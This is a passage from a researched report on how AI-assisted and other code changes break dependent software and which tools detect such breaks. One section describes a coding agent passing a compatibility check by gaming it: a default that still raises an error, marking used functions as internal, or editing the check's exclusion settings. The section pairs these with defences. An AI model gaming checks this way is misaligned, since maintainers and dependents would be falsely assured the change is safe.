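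The evidence is weaker for the particular fixes that broke people's backups. According to rsync's release notes, three outside researchers reported the first of the two symlink vulnerabilities, and Tridgell found the second while checking for similar problems. It is unclear from the notes whether any of them used AI. Rsync's security fixes had also broken legitimate paths in 2022 and 2025, before the flood began.

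The flood of reports probably explains why rsync had so many security releases in 2026 better than it explains any single mistake. Claude could also have contributed to the mistakes. Tridgell turned to AI tools partly because he had so many reports to handle. Without the tools, he might have fixed fewer vulnerabilities or taken longer, which would have meant fewer regressions for backup users but more time for attackers.

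If Claude makes more mistakes than Tridgell, rsync's users would benefit from closer review of Claude's code. If the problem is instead haste, they would benefit more from wider testing before a release, whoever writes the code.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

chardet and rsync became well-documented cases because many people use them, their maintainers disclosed Claude's role, and something broke. A release that lacks any one of these features is much less likely to attract attention.

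Suppose developers publish 1,000 releases with AI and 1,000 without it, and 20 in each group break other software. If journalists and commenters publicize five of the AI failures but only one of the others, AI will look five times as dangerous even though the failure rates are equal. The regressions in rsync 3.4.0 caused far less argument than version 3.4.3 did, even though one of them lasted 16 months.

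Successful changes leave much less of a record. In chardet 7.5.0, Blanchard and Claude changed how the package scores possible encodings, which made detection almost three times as fast on average. In 7.6.0 they added a compiled component that made it faster still. According to the changelog, neither change altered the results, and no later entry corrects either one, so hardly anyone outside the project would have had a reason to notice them.

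Disclosure may also become less common. One participant in the Hacker News discussion predicted that other maintainers would respond to the attacks on Tridgell by removing Claude's name from their commits. Future breaks from AI-assisted changes would then look like breaks from human-written ones, and the recorded cases would come mainly from maintainers who still disclosed their use of AI.

To estimate how often AI-assisted releases break other software, researchers would have to choose a set of releases before knowing their outcomes. They would then have to determine how much of each release AI wrote and check what happened to the dependents of every release, including those nobody complained about.

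## Can comparing two versions reveal a break before release?

The faults in chardet and rsync were found only after people had installed the releases. A tool can catch some breaks before release by comparing the old code with the new. It can detect that a function has disappeared or needs an extra argument, even if no test covers the function and nobody knows who uses it.

### How the comparison works

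Suppose the maintainers of a small Python package for dates are about to publish version 2.4.0. The current version, 2.3.0, has two public functions:

```python
def parse_date(text, strict=False): ...
def format_date(date): ...
```

In the new version, each takes one more argument:

```python
def parse_date(text, strict=False, timezone=None): ...
def format_date(date, style): ...
```

A comparison tool checks the release in four steps.

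1. It extracts the public interface of both versions, which consists of the functions, classes and other elements that dependents may use, along with their arguments. It skips private elements and the code inside each function.
2. It matches the elements by their full names. An element that exists only in the old version counts as removed, and one that exists only in the new version counts as added.
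3. It classifies each difference by rule. The new `timezone` argument is optional, so every existing call to `parse_date` still works. The new `style` argument is required, so a dependent that calls `format_date(d)` now gets an error.
4. It compares the result with the version number. Semantic versioning doesn't allow a breaking change in a minor release, so the tool reports a violation. The maintainers can call the release 3.0.0 or make `style` optional.

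The first step can be difficult because internal code can affect the public interface. *ROSEAU* (Latappy, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) describes a Java library with an internal class A and a public class B that inherits from it. A dependent has its own class that extends B. If the maintainers add an abstract method to A, the dependent's class no longer compiles. A reviewer could easily miss this because the patch changes only an internal class. To catch it, a tool has to work out everything that B inherits.

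### Java

The best-known Java tools, japicmp and Revapi, compare compiled packages. Latappy and colleagues built Roseau, which can also read source code directly. It has more than 30 rules for changes to classes, methods and fields.

The researchers tested all three tools on 267 small changes to an artificial library. Each change came with a short program that used the affected part. A change counted as breaking if its program no longer compiled or linked against the new version. By that test, 181 of the changes were breaking. They also timed the tools on Java 21's standard library, which has about four million lines of code.

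| Tool | Reports that were correct | Breaking changes found | Time for the standard library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roseau | 98% | 99% | 5 seconds compiled, 19 seconds from source |
| Revapi | 85% | 97% | 149 seconds compiled |
| japicmp | 90% | 82% | 5 seconds compiled |

Roseau's lead may be smaller in practice. Its developers also revised the benchmark. Each case contains only one change, and rare changes to Java's type system count as much as deleted methods, which are far more common in real releases.

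Roseau's speed advantage is more certain, because it doesn't need to build the code. Building is slow, and only about half of the Java projects on GitHub can be built automatically. Roseau analysed all 6,839 commits in the history of Guava, Google's library of Java utilities, in 13 minutes. Compiling and packaging them, at about 69 seconds each, would have taken more than five days. A project could therefore run Roseau on every commit, or an agent could run it after every edit.

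A project that checks individual commits has to choose which older version to compare them with. In February 2016, a single Guava commit removed 270 methods to roll back an earlier addition. If no release had included those methods, removing them couldn't have broken any dependent. Comparing each pull request with the latest release avoids such false alarms, but it also reports every break from earlier pull requests again. A project could compare each pull request with both the latest release and the code just before the change, and report only the breaks that appear in both comparisons.

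### Rust

The tool cargo-semver-checks compares two versions of a Rust package (a "crate") and reports changes that the version number doesn't allow. In *Semver violations are common, better tooling is the answer*, Nowak and Gruevski (2023) ran it on 14,389 minor and patch releases of the 1,000 most downloaded crates. They confirmed 3,062 violations in 464 of those releases (3.22%). Of the 1,000 crates, 172 had at least one release with a violation.

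To confirm a violation, the researchers generated a "witness", a short program that compiles with the old version but not the new one. One common violation was adding a value to an enum, a type with a fixed list of possible values. Rust won't compile a program that handles the values one by one and leaves one out, so the addition breaks programs that previously handled them all.

The 3.22% is a minimum because it excludes violations that the tool had no rule for or that the researchers couldn't generate a witness for. The most popular crates also probably have unusually experienced maintainers. On Maven, 20.1% of minor and patch releases had a breaking change, but for these reasons Rust releases aren't necessarily six times as safe.

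The tool also raised many false alarms. Nowak and Gruevski discarded about 10,000 other reports as wrong or inconclusive, so they confirmed fewer than one in four. More than 6,000 of the discarded reports concerned items that maintainers had hidden from the documentation, which come with weaker promises of compatibility. The Rust Project has since traced over 90% of false alarms to items that a crate re-exports from other crates. Both accounts can be right only if the later figure excludes hidden items, perhaps because the tool's developers had fixed that problem by then.

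According to the Rust Project's *Continue resolving cargo-semver-checks blockers for merging into cargo*, cargo-semver-checks now has 245 rules but still can't detect that a function's argument has changed from a number to text. The project plans to build the tool into `cargo publish`, the command that publishes a crate. It would then block a release that violates semantic versioning unless the maintainer overrides the check.

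### Python and JavaScript

Python packages have no built-in list of public methods and the types they accept, as compiled Java classes do. A package can rename functions, import them from elsewhere or create them while it loads, so its source code doesn't always show what dependents can use. AexPy therefore loads each version of the package and inspects the resulting objects, then analyses the source code for more information about types. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, AexPy found 86.9% of known breaking changes in its developers' evaluation, and 93.5% of its reports were correct.

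Tools that compare two versions are still weak at detecting type changes, partly because many Python functions don't declare what they return. If a maintainer changes such a function to return a dictionary instead of a list, its name and arguments stay the same, so a tool has to infer the change from the function's body.

JavaScript is harder still, because programs can add or replace parts of an object at any time. One tool in the review, TSINFER-NODE, tried to infer types from the objects in memory and found only 14 of 176 breaking changes. Among other mistakes, it confused arrays with objects that resembled them. Another tool, Diagnose, forces more of the code to run to observe more objects, and found about 60%.

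Lodash's change to `_.sample` is a borderline case, because a tool that compared lists of arguments could have reported that the count argument was missing. But JavaScript functions can use arguments they don't declare, so those lists don't reliably show what a call will do.

### Which dependents would break?

*BREAKBOT* (Ochoa, Degueule and Falleri, 2022) presents a tool that helps maintainers of Java libraries see whether the breaking changes in a pull request matter to dependents. BreakBot builds the library with and without the proposed change and uses japicmp to list the breaking changes. It then searches the source code of dependents chosen by the maintainers for uses of the affected parts, without needing to build those dependents. Its report links each breaking change to the lines it would break.

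The researchers tried it on an old pull request to Spoon, a library for analysing Java code. The pull request removed several classes that Spoon's maintainers had marked as deprecated (due for removal) two months earlier, along with the tests for one of them. Three months later, the maintainers realised they had broken two important dependents, Astor and DSpot, and restored the code.

BreakBot took two minutes to check 13 dependents. It found 13 breaking changes, which affected 32 places in five dependents, including Astor and DSpot. It found no uses of one removed class in any of the 13 dependents, so removing that class was probably safe.

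The count of five dependents is too high, however. The other three seem to be counted only because they used a class that the pull request had newly marked as deprecated, which normally produces a warning and doesn't stop a program from working. The tool also covers only the dependents on its own list, which would never include a company's private code that uses Spoon.

### When the interface stays the same

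All these tools ignore most of the code inside functions, so they usually miss behavioural breaks. *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested five tools on 308 Java methods whose behaviour had changed. Revapi flagged only 30 of them, and Clirr flagged one. For some of the tools, the test counted a method as flagged even if the tool named only the right class.

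Comparing the interfaces of the two versions could have revealed only one of chardet's six problems, the missing import path. A tool that also checks whether the version number permits such a change would have accepted even that in a major release.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues built Sembid to look for behavioural breaks in Java methods whose declarations haven't changed. It follows the calls that a public method makes and finds the internal code that differs between versions. It then graphs how the output depends on the input in each version and measures how much the two graphs differ. Finally, it checks whether old input can trigger the difference and whether the difference reaches the method's result.

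Sembid found 278 of the 308 behavioural breaks (90.3%). It also raised 64 false alarms, or 18.7% of its 342 reports. In a second test, on four upgrades with 3,846 public methods, it found 72 of 78 breaks with 20 false alarms, while the libraries' own tests found 16.

Of the 64 false alarms, 24 came from code that maintainers had rewritten without changing what it did, such as a loop rewritten in a newer style. Such false alarms could be a serious problem with coding agents if they often rewrite code while fixing something else. They are also one reason *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* considers Sembid unsuitable for JavaScript.

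To limit false alarms, Sembid gives less weight to patterns that are common in bug fixes. The most common pattern, found in 41.9% of the fixes its developers studied, was adding or broadening a set of conditions, often to reject invalid input. But dependents may rely on a package accepting that input. The fix in rsync 3.4.3 that rejected legitimate backup paths also added a stricter check, so a tool that weights patterns the same way could have classified it as harmless.

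Sharma and Lam's *Detecting Exception-Related Behavioural Breaking Changes with UnCheckGuard* focuses on one kind of behavioural break, new unchecked exceptions, which are errors that a Java method can raise without declaring them. UnCheckGuard looks for these in the library methods that a dependent calls, then estimates whether the values the dependent passes in could trigger them.

One such exception appeared between versions 4.4.6 and 4.4.16 of httpcore, a library for web connections. The newer version rejects an empty host name. HttpAsyncClientUtils, which depends on httpcore, leaves the host name empty by default, so it crashes after the upgrade if someone turns on its proxy option.

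Sharma and Lam found 15,678 calls to methods with a new exception. After their tool discarded exceptions that the dependents' values couldn't trigger, 1,708 calls remained. They tried to trigger the exception in 21 of these cases and succeeded in 3. In some of the others, the dependent already checked the value or always passed a safe one. If those 21 cases are typical, about six in seven of the 1,708 warnings are about exceptions that can't currently occur. Some of these warnings could still be useful, because a later edit to the dependent could remove the check or pass an unsafe value.

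### Was the change intended?

Even a tool that found every change in behaviour couldn't determine which changes were mistakes. Researchers call this the oracle problem. A language model might help by using the issue, the patch and the documentation to infer whether the author intended the change.

No published study seems to have measured how often models make this judgement correctly or how many false alarms they raise. The nearest evidence comes from *BreakGuard* (2026), which evaluates tests that language models wrote for Java projects to detect breaking library updates. The tests mostly caught crashes and largely missed other changes in behaviour. A crash is easy to recognise as a failure, but a test can catch a wrong result, such as an incorrect date, only if its author knows the right one.

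A model would also need help finding the relevant evidence. Chen and colleagues, who studied how to repair broken dependents, found that the full diff between two library versions is far too large for an agent to read.

Edits to existing tests would be a good first thing to check. Chen and colleagues' review reports that 267 of the 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Mostafa and colleagues' study (90.2%) came with changes to the library's own tests, while only 82 (27.7%) appeared in its documentation. A project could flag every pull request that changes the expected result of an existing test, then ask a model or a person whether the issue called for that change. Harmless changes often involve edits to tests too, so this could raise false alarms, and the rate is unknown.

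Correctly judging whether a change is intended solves only part of the problem, because intended changes can also break dependent software. The developers of httpcore very probably meant to reject empty host names, but HttpAsyncClientUtils still crashes. If a change is unintended, the author should fix it before release. If it is intended, the maintainers have to decide whether to warn dependents, provide a transition period or wait for a major version.

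*Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) proposes that maintainers write contracts, which are promises about a function's behaviour that a tool can check, such as that it never returns an empty value. Contracts would replace some guesses about intent with explicit promises, but adding them to old code takes a lot of work. They also wouldn't protect dependents that rely on behaviour nobody promised.

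### Using these checks with coding agents

An interface check can block a pull request until the author removes the break or a maintainer approves it. An agent can also run the check while it works and use the report as feedback. cargo-semver-checks suits this use because each report lists the broken rule, the affected item and its location in the code. In the date package, an agent that had made `style` a required argument could read the report and add a default that keeps the old format.

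It could also satisfy the check like this:

```python
def format_date(date, style=None):
    if style is None:
        raise ValueError("style is required")
```

The argument is now optional, so the interface comparison passes, but `format_date(d)` still fails as it did before. A tool like UnCheckGuard for Python, if one existed, might detect the new error. If the agent instead tried to pass the check by choosing a default that put the month before the day, the tool would not detect the change. Dependents that had printed 3 April as `03/04` would then print `04/03` without raising an error.

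This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because the second version satisfies an instruction to finish the task and make the check pass. People can make the same mistake, but an agent can try many versions in a few minutes and stop at the first one that passes.

An agent could also pass the check in other ways. Many tools skip code that maintainers have marked as internal or experimental, so an agent could add that mark to a function that people already use. It could also edit the check's settings. BreakBot, for example, reads its exclusions from a file in the library's own repository. Or it could raise the major version, but dependents with loose version ranges would still receive the breaking change. There is no good evidence on how often agents do any of these things.

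A project can close some of these routes by reading the check's settings from its main branch, so a pull request can't change the rules it is checked against. It can also require a person to approve overrides, new exclusions and major versions. To catch the rewritten `format_date`, it could keep a set of ordinary calls from the previous release's documentation, run them on both versions and compare the results. The agent shouldn't be able to edit that set.

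False alarms also matter more if an agent acts on them automatically. About one in five of Sembid's reports were wrong, and an agent that acted on all of them might undo useful improvements or add code to preserve behaviour that had never changed. A check with that error rate is better for directing a reviewer's attention than for blocking a pull request. Roseau's reports are accurate enough to block one, at least on its benchmark, though a maintainer should still be able to override them.

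## Can change impact analysis show who will be affected?

Comparing two versions shows what has changed, but a maintainer also needs to know which code the change could affect. Change impact analysis is the set of methods for finding that code. BreakBot does a simple version of this by searching dependents for direct uses of a changed class. More thorough tools also follow indirect connections, where one function calls a second, which calls the changed one.

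### Following a change backwards

Suppose a company's billing package uses a package for dates. Between them, the two packages have six functions:

| Function | Package | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| `clean_text` | dates | nothing |
| `parse_date` | dates | `clean_text` |
| `format_date` | dates | nothing |
| `load_invoice` | billing | `parse_date` |
| `monthly_total` | billing | `load_invoice` |
| `print_receipt` | billing | `format_date` |

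The date package has a test for `parse_date`, and the billing package has tests for `monthly_total` and `print_receipt`. An agent rewrites `clean_text`, which no longer removes trailing spaces. A tool would then go through four steps:

1. It lists the changed elements. Here there is only one, `clean_text`.
2. It builds a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function it calls. Most tools also record which files import each other and which classes inherit from which.
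3. It follows the arrows backwards from the change. `clean_text` leads to `parse_date`, then to `load_invoice`, and then to `monthly_total`.
4. It reports the code and tests it has reached. These are the three functions from step 3 and the tests for `parse_date` and `monthly_total`.

The report leaves out `format_date`, `print_receipt` and the receipt test, because no path connects them to the change.

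If the tool had read only the date package, it would have stopped at `parse_date` and its test, which may well pass. If it had used only the lists of dependencies, it would have flagged the whole billing package without showing where to look. It would also have flagged every other package that uses the date package, even those that call only `format_date`.

The report lists what the change could affect, which is usually more than what it breaks. `load_invoice` fails only if some invoice has a date with a trailing space, and the graph doesn't show whether any invoice does.

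### Choosing which tests to run

Developers have long used these methods for regression test selection, which saves time by running only the tests that a change could affect. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) reviews the main approaches and cites a study by Elbaum and colleagues in which even simple ways of choosing tests greatly reduced the time spent running them.

Chianti, a Java tool from 2004, compares the call graphs of two versions to find how a change affects individual methods. Other tools work with larger units, such as classes or files. Legunsen and colleagues studied static test selection, which reads the code without running it, and found that tracking dependencies between classes was fairly precise. Gligoric and colleagues proposed a dynamic technique that records which files each test uses while it runs. When a developer edits a file, the tool reruns only the tests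 that used it.

The dynamic method can detect connections that are hard to find by reading the code, but it needs a recording of every test. Recording them is easy within one repository, where the tests already run regularly. To use the method across an ecosystem, a package's maintainers would have to run the tests of all its dependents.

### Missed effects and false alarms

A static call graph can miss real connections and include false ones. This line of Python shows why:

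```python
parser = getattr(dates, "parse_" + kind)
```

A program can build a function's name while it runs and then look the function up, a technique known as reflection. For example, it might form the name by adding `kind`, a value from a settings file, to `parse_`. A tool then can't tell from the code whether the program uses `parse_date`. The tool may miss an affected program if it ignores the lookup, and it will probably raise false alarms if it assumes the program uses every function whose name starts with `parse_`.

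A more common difficulty is a call whose target depends on an object's type when the program runs. Many tools handle such calls with class hierarchy analysis, which adds an arrow to every matching function in the package and its dependencies (*What's in a Package?*, 2024). *Präzi* (Hejderup, Beller and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of analysis to Rust packages. A typical such call had nine possible targets, and one in a package for shrinking web pages had 15,460. These calls accounted for nearly 80% of the arrows in the data.

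In theory, no tool can find every real call in every program without also including some false ones, so developers have to decide whether missing real calls or including false ones is worse. Security researchers often accept false calls because a missed vulnerability can do serious harm. But false calls can also lead a tool to list 500 tests when only three matter, and a coding agent may then run out of time or ignore the list.

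Python is especially hard to analyse because a variable can refer to a function, and programs often pass functions around. *PyCG* (2021) presents a tool that tracks assignments to work out which functions each variable could refer to. Its developers also tried it on dependency impact analysis.

A language model may be able to remove some of the false alarms. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) describes katIA, a tool for Java that first uses static analysis to list code that may need to change. It then gives language-model agents the list, the original edits and the bug report. One agent judges whether each item needs to change and gives its evidence, and another uses that evidence to refine the list. katIA follows an earlier system, RIPPLE, whose developers found that combining dependency analysis with a language model improved the results.

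But katIA predicts which other code in the same project a developer should edit, not which dependents will break. A model that starts from the static list is also more likely to remove false alarms than to find effects the graph missed.

### Giving an agent a map of the tests

TDAD (Test-Driven Agentic Development), a tool by Alonso and colleagues, uses impact analysis to help an agent check its patch before submitting it. It reads a Python repository and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. It links tests to code partly by name, because a file called `test_dates.py` probably tests `dates.py`.

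TDAD then scores each test by how closely it connects to the changed code. With the default settings, a test that directly covers the code scores about 0.97 out of 1. A test that reaches it through a chain of up to three calls scores about 0.66, and a test that only imports the changed file scores about 0.49. The agent receives a text file that maps source files to test files, along with short instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

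The researchers tested this in March 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that ran on a home computer. They compared an ordinary agent with one told to write tests before code and one given both that instruction and the map.

| Result | Ordinary agent | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
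| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The share of broken tests fell by 70% with the map, but the agent's patches broke something about as often as before. The patches that did so broke fewer tests on average.

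Even that improvement comes almost entirely from two tasks, which account for 390 of the 407 failures that the map appeared to prevent. In one, the ordinary agent's patch broke all 322 existing tests, while the patch written with the map broke 12. In the other, the ordinary agent broke all 80 tests, while the agent with the map didn't produce a patch.

The bad result for test-first instructions also comes mostly from a few patches, with four causing 683 of the 799 failures. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe regressions. Without those five, the share of broken tests is 1.84% for the ordinary agent, 1.59% with test-first instructions and 1.74% with the map.

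Preventing the worst patches would still be valuable. But a patch that breaks every test has probably stopped the package from loading, and an agent could discover that by running almost any test. To show that the map helps agents choose the right tests, researchers would need to use more tasks and compare against an agent that runs randomly selected tests.

The researchers suggest that test-first instructions might do harm because the longer instructions took up part of the limited amount of text the model could read at once, and because the agent attempted more ambitious fixes. Both reasons are plausible for a small model, but Alonso and colleagues note that the best models may not have this problem.

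The table shows that the agent with the map submitted fewer patches, but the agent with test-first instructions alone submitted almost as few. The instructions therefore probably explain most of the drop. The paper suggests a different reason, that the agent with the map held back when it saw a high risk.

In a second experiment on 25 tasks, another small model resolved eight issues with the map and six without it. It broke no existing tests either way, so this experiment provides no evidence about regressions.

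TDAD's map covers only tests in the repository being edited. In the billing example, it would direct the agent to the test for `parse_date` but not to the one for `monthly_total`.

### Joining call graphs across packages

To find `monthly_total`, a tool needs a graph that includes both packages. *Software Ecosystem Call Graph for Dependency Management* (Hejderup, van Deursen and Gousios, 2018) proposed a single graph for a whole ecosystem, with a version attached to each function. One reason was the left-pad incident of 2016, when removing an 11-line package from npm broke many seemingly unrelated projects.

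Präzi applies the idea to crates.io, the Rust registry. It downloads the releases, builds a call graph for each one, and labels every function with its package and version. It then works out which versions Rust's package manager would have installed on a chosen date and joins their graphs. The graph for February 2020 has 44 million functions and 216 million calls. According to the announcement of an early version, maintainers could use such a graph to count the packages that still rely on a deprecated function.

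Hejderup and colleagues found that the average package called at least one function in 78.8% of its direct dependencies but in only 40% of its transitive ones. Package-level data therefore overstates a change's reach more when the change is in a transitive dependency than when it is in a direct one.

The European Union funded similar research on Java through the FASTEN project. One FASTEN study, *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023), covered about 3 million package versions released on Maven between September 2021 and September 2022. Around 1.1 million of them had a dependency with a known vulnerability, but only 1.2% of those could reach the vulnerable code.

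| Vulnerable package | Package versions that depend on it | Package versions that can reach the vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| jackson-databind | 233,430 | 1,153 (0.5%) |
| netty-codec-http | 142,177 | 90 (0.06%) |
| dom4j | 47,820 | 1,438 (3.0%) |
| guava | 42,084 | 84 (0.2%) |

The researchers located the vulnerable code by finding the methods that the security patch had modified. The last column therefore also estimates how many package versions could be affected if the patch accidentally changed how those methods behave. For jackson-databind, the call graph shortens the list of potentially affected versions by more than 99%.

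The analysis also changes how packages rank by risk. The flaw in dom4j could reach more package versions than the one in jackson-databind, even though dom4j had about a fifth as many dependents. A maintainer who judged risk by the number of dependents would have wrongly ranked jackson-databind higher.

The overall 1.2% could be too high, because the graphs contain some false arrows and Mir and colleagues didn't check whether a program could supply the input that triggers a flaw. It could be too low, because they needed a patch to identify the vulnerable methods, and security reports don't always link to one. They also counted versions, so a project with 50 releases could count 50 times.

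Security flaws may also be atypical, since many are in rarely used code. Some functions are so widely used that a call graph barely shortens the list of dependents to check. In the Rust data for February 2020, about 30% of packages, or roughly 7,500, could reach a single function in log, a package for recording messages. That is too many for a maintainer to check by hand. For chardet, a call graph would probably have flagged most dependents, because `detect()` is the main reason people install the package.

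### What the graph leaves out

Hejderup and colleagues manually checked 34 cases where package data and the call graph gave different results. The package data was wrong in 27 of them, usually because it included a transitive dependency that the package could never reach. The call graph was wrong in the other seven. In six of those, the package used a type or a constant from its dependency without calling a function, and in the seventh it called a function written in C.

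Those omissions could matter a lot for breaking changes, because changed constants affected many of the programs in Li and colleagues' Go study. A graph that contains only function calls would miss any program that used only those constants from the changed package. A tool can add arrows for types and constants, as many do for imports and inheritance, but this makes the graph larger, and building it takes more computation.

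Hejderup and colleagues recommend call graphs for transitive dependencies. For direct dependencies, they recommend package data unless precision is important, because it gives similar results with far fewer resources. Where shared data is central, they suggest using package data or adding a separate check for the shared data.

A graph built from a registry also leaves out company software, most finished applications, and scripts such as those that run rsync. Private programs may still use a function even if the graph shows no callers for it.

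Even a complete graph shows only which dependents are worth testing. Their own tests can then reveal some of the failures.

### Building the graph and keeping it current

Hejderup and colleagues needed ten days on four servers to build call graphs for 142,301 Rust releases. They started with 208,023, but many couldn't be compiled or had dependencies that no longer existed. Mir and colleagues needed about two months to analyse the Maven packages on a server with 128 processor cores. At the rate in their sample, developers would have published around 500,000 more versions in that time.

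New releases also make old results out of date. If a package accepts a range of versions of a dependency, each new release of that dependency can change the package's call graph, even though the package's own code stays the same.

Keshani (2021), in *Scalable Call Graph Constructor for Maven*, proposed building a partial call graph for each package once, without its dependencies. When someone needs the complete graph for a project, the tool retrieves the parts and joins them. In a test on ten sets of dependencies, the standard tool OPAL took 18 minutes and 46 seconds. Keshani's method took 13 minutes and 8 seconds the first time, and 8 minutes and 34 seconds once it had stored all the parts. Nearly all of the remaining time went into joining the parts, so the analysis is still slow even when they are all stored.

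Another way to save time is to ignore distant dependencies. In the Maven study, a search of direct dependencies alone found 55.8% of the affected package versions, and a search three levels deep found 94%. Mir and colleagues estimate that stopping at three levels would make the analysis of large projects about six times faster. Missing the other 6% might be acceptable for a routine compatibility check, but probably not for a serious vulnerability.

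A maintainer can check one pull request without graphing the whole ecosystem. The tool could select packages that depend on the changed one, then build and store graphs for the few hundred most popular. For the next pull request, it would only have to update the out-of-date graphs and search backwards from the new edits. The search is quick because it follows arrows already in the graphs.

The same analysis can start from a dependent. Uppdatera, which Chen and colleagues mention in their study of repairing broken dependents, lists the changed library functions that a particular project can reach. Each project then needs only its own graph, but its developers learn of a problem only after the library's maintainers have released the change.

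### Do agents look beyond the repository they are editing?

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one repository and don't reward it for checking any others. Two benchmarks from late 2026 test whether agents can make a change that spans several repositories.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bug fixes and features, each of which had required changes to at least two repositories. In 80% of the tasks, one repository used something that another provided. The agent could see all the repositories it had to change, and often others from the same ecosystem.

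The best of seven set-ups, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 42.5% of the tasks. It got at least one repository right in 83.3% of the tasks, so it often finished only part of a task. In 37.7% of its failures, it failed to identify a repository that needed a change. For example, a request for Sentry, an error-tracking service, covered its Go, Python and Ruby packages, but the agent changed only the Go one. In 59.4% of the failures, it edited every necessary repository but got something wrong.

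One of those mistakes would have been hard to catch with local tests. The agent had to make two Sentry programs exchange structured information about an error, but it made both use plain text instead. The tests it wrote also used plain text, so they passed even though the format was wrong.

The researchers also gave the agent 89 of the tasks one repository at a time. It completed 32 of them, and 36 when it could work on all the repositories together, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in one task for Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the agent made wrong assumptions about the repository it couldn't see and wrote incompatible code. When it could see both repositories, it used one as a guide to the other.

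In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule for choosing tasks. They tested every combination of old and updated repositories and kept a task only if it failed until all the updates were in place. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, completing 58.5% of the 171 tasks. The most common cause of its failures, at 44.2%, was that its changes to different repositories were incompatible with each other.

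When the researchers divided the two-repository tasks so that the agent had to change only one side, its success rate rose to 64.6%. Coordinating changes across the two repositories therefore adds some difficulty, but many of the tasks would be hard even without it.

In both benchmarks, the researchers supplied the repositories and asked for a change that involved several of them. A maintainer who asks an agent to speed up a date parser is unlikely to mention the billing package or provide its code. No published study seems to have measured how often agents look for dependents without being asked. The WideSWE results aren't encouraging, since the best agent sometimes overlooked repositories already in its workspace.

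Other research gives agents more context about the packages they use. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues, 2026) presents CrossCoder, which joins a repository and its libraries in one graph. It finds the exact version of each library the project uses, reads the source code, and selects relevant parts for the language model. This raised the share of correct solutions on the first attempt by up to 6.3%.

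CrossCoder helps an agent call other people's code correctly, but its graph covers only upstream code. It could show an agent editing the billing package how `parse_date` works, but it would have no record of the billing package if the agent were editing the date package instead.

With a joined call graph, a tool could write a file like TDAD's for each public function, listing the dependents that reach it and the tests most likely to reveal a problem. An agent working on `clean_text` would look up `parse_date`, find `monthly_total`, and run its test before submitting the patch. For a function with thousands of dependents, the tool would have to choose a small sample, preferably of projects that use the function in different ways.

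An agent could also misuse such a file. If the agent found no callers there for an old function, it might delete the function to simplify the code, even though private programs still relied on it. The maintainers would need to tell the agent to use the file only to find tests, and to follow the usual deprecation process before removing anything public.

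## Would running dependents' tests catch hidden breaks?

To find out whether the rewritten `clean_text` in the date package breaks `monthly_total` in the billing package, someone has to run the billing package's tests with the new code. Reverse-dependency testing does this for many dependents at once, ideally before a release:

1. The tester chooses some of the package's dependents.
2. The tester installs each one with the current version of the package and runs its tests. A dependent whose tests already fail drops out, because a later failure would reveal nothing about the new version.
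3. The tester installs the new version, changes nothing else and runs the same tests again.
4. The tester examines only the tests that passed with the old version and failed with the new one.

In the example, the test for `monthly_total` passes in step 2. It fails in step 3 if one of its invoices has a date with a trailing space.

Dependents' tests are especially useful for checking agents' patches. The dependents' developers wrote them earlier and separately, so the tests are unlikely to repeat an agent's mistake. An agent working on the date package also can't edit them. The tests check behaviour that dependents rely on, whether or not the maintainers promised it.

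### Who already does this?

Rust's developers use a tool called Crater to test changes to the Rust compiler and related tools, not new versions of libraries. It runs each Rust package it can with the old compiler and then the new one, and reports a regression if only the second run fails (Cargo contributor guide, *Crater*). In LeVasseur's *Interview with Jan David Nose* (2025), Nose, then an engineer on Rust's infrastructure team, estimated that Crater covers roughly 60% of packages. When Crater reports a regression, the compiler team then decides whether the breakage is acceptable or the change needs more work.

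A Crater run takes three to four days if it only checks whether the code compiles, and five to six on average for a full build, with or without tests, according to rustc-dev-guide's *Crater*. Rust's routine checks therefore run the tests of only a few sample projects, such as the search tool ripgrep (rustc-dev-guide's *Ecosystem testing*).

One Crater run found a problem in randline, a Rust project whose tests relied on internal details of Cargo, Rust's package manager. A member of the Cargo team warned randline's developer, alexwlchan, that a future version of Cargo would break the tests. In *My randline project is tested by Crater*, alexwlchan traces the problem to an old version of another package and is in no hurry to fix it. Without Crater, alexwlchan would probably have learned of it only after the new Cargo came out.

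Debian, a Linux distribution, tests a new version of a package before moving it from its "unstable" collection to "testing", which later becomes the stable release. According to Debian's *Solutions to common policy decisions*, it runs the tests of the new version and of every package that depends on it, then compares the results with the current ones. A regression can block the move or delay it while maintainers investigate, depending on the settings. Gevers (2018) announced the system in May 2018 in *autopkgtest results influencing migration from unstable to testing*, and expected regressions to block the move eventually. A month later, Debian (2018) gave the usual delay as ten extra days.

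A dependent's test may fail because the update exposed a bug in the test, rather than because the new version is wrong, as the Debian Wiki notes. Debian puts the maintainers of the two packages in touch, since one knows what changed and the other knows what the test checks.

Debian's tests protect Debian users but not people who install the same version from PyPI, because the tests usually start after the upstream maintainers have released it.

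CRAN, the registry for the R language, checks dependents when maintainers submit a new version. Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, say CRAN requires library maintainers and their users to negotiate over the burden of a change. Node.js's CITGM (Canary in the Gold Mine) tool runs the tests of selected npm packages on a new version of Node.js. Like Crater, it tests changes to the platform, not new versions of packages.

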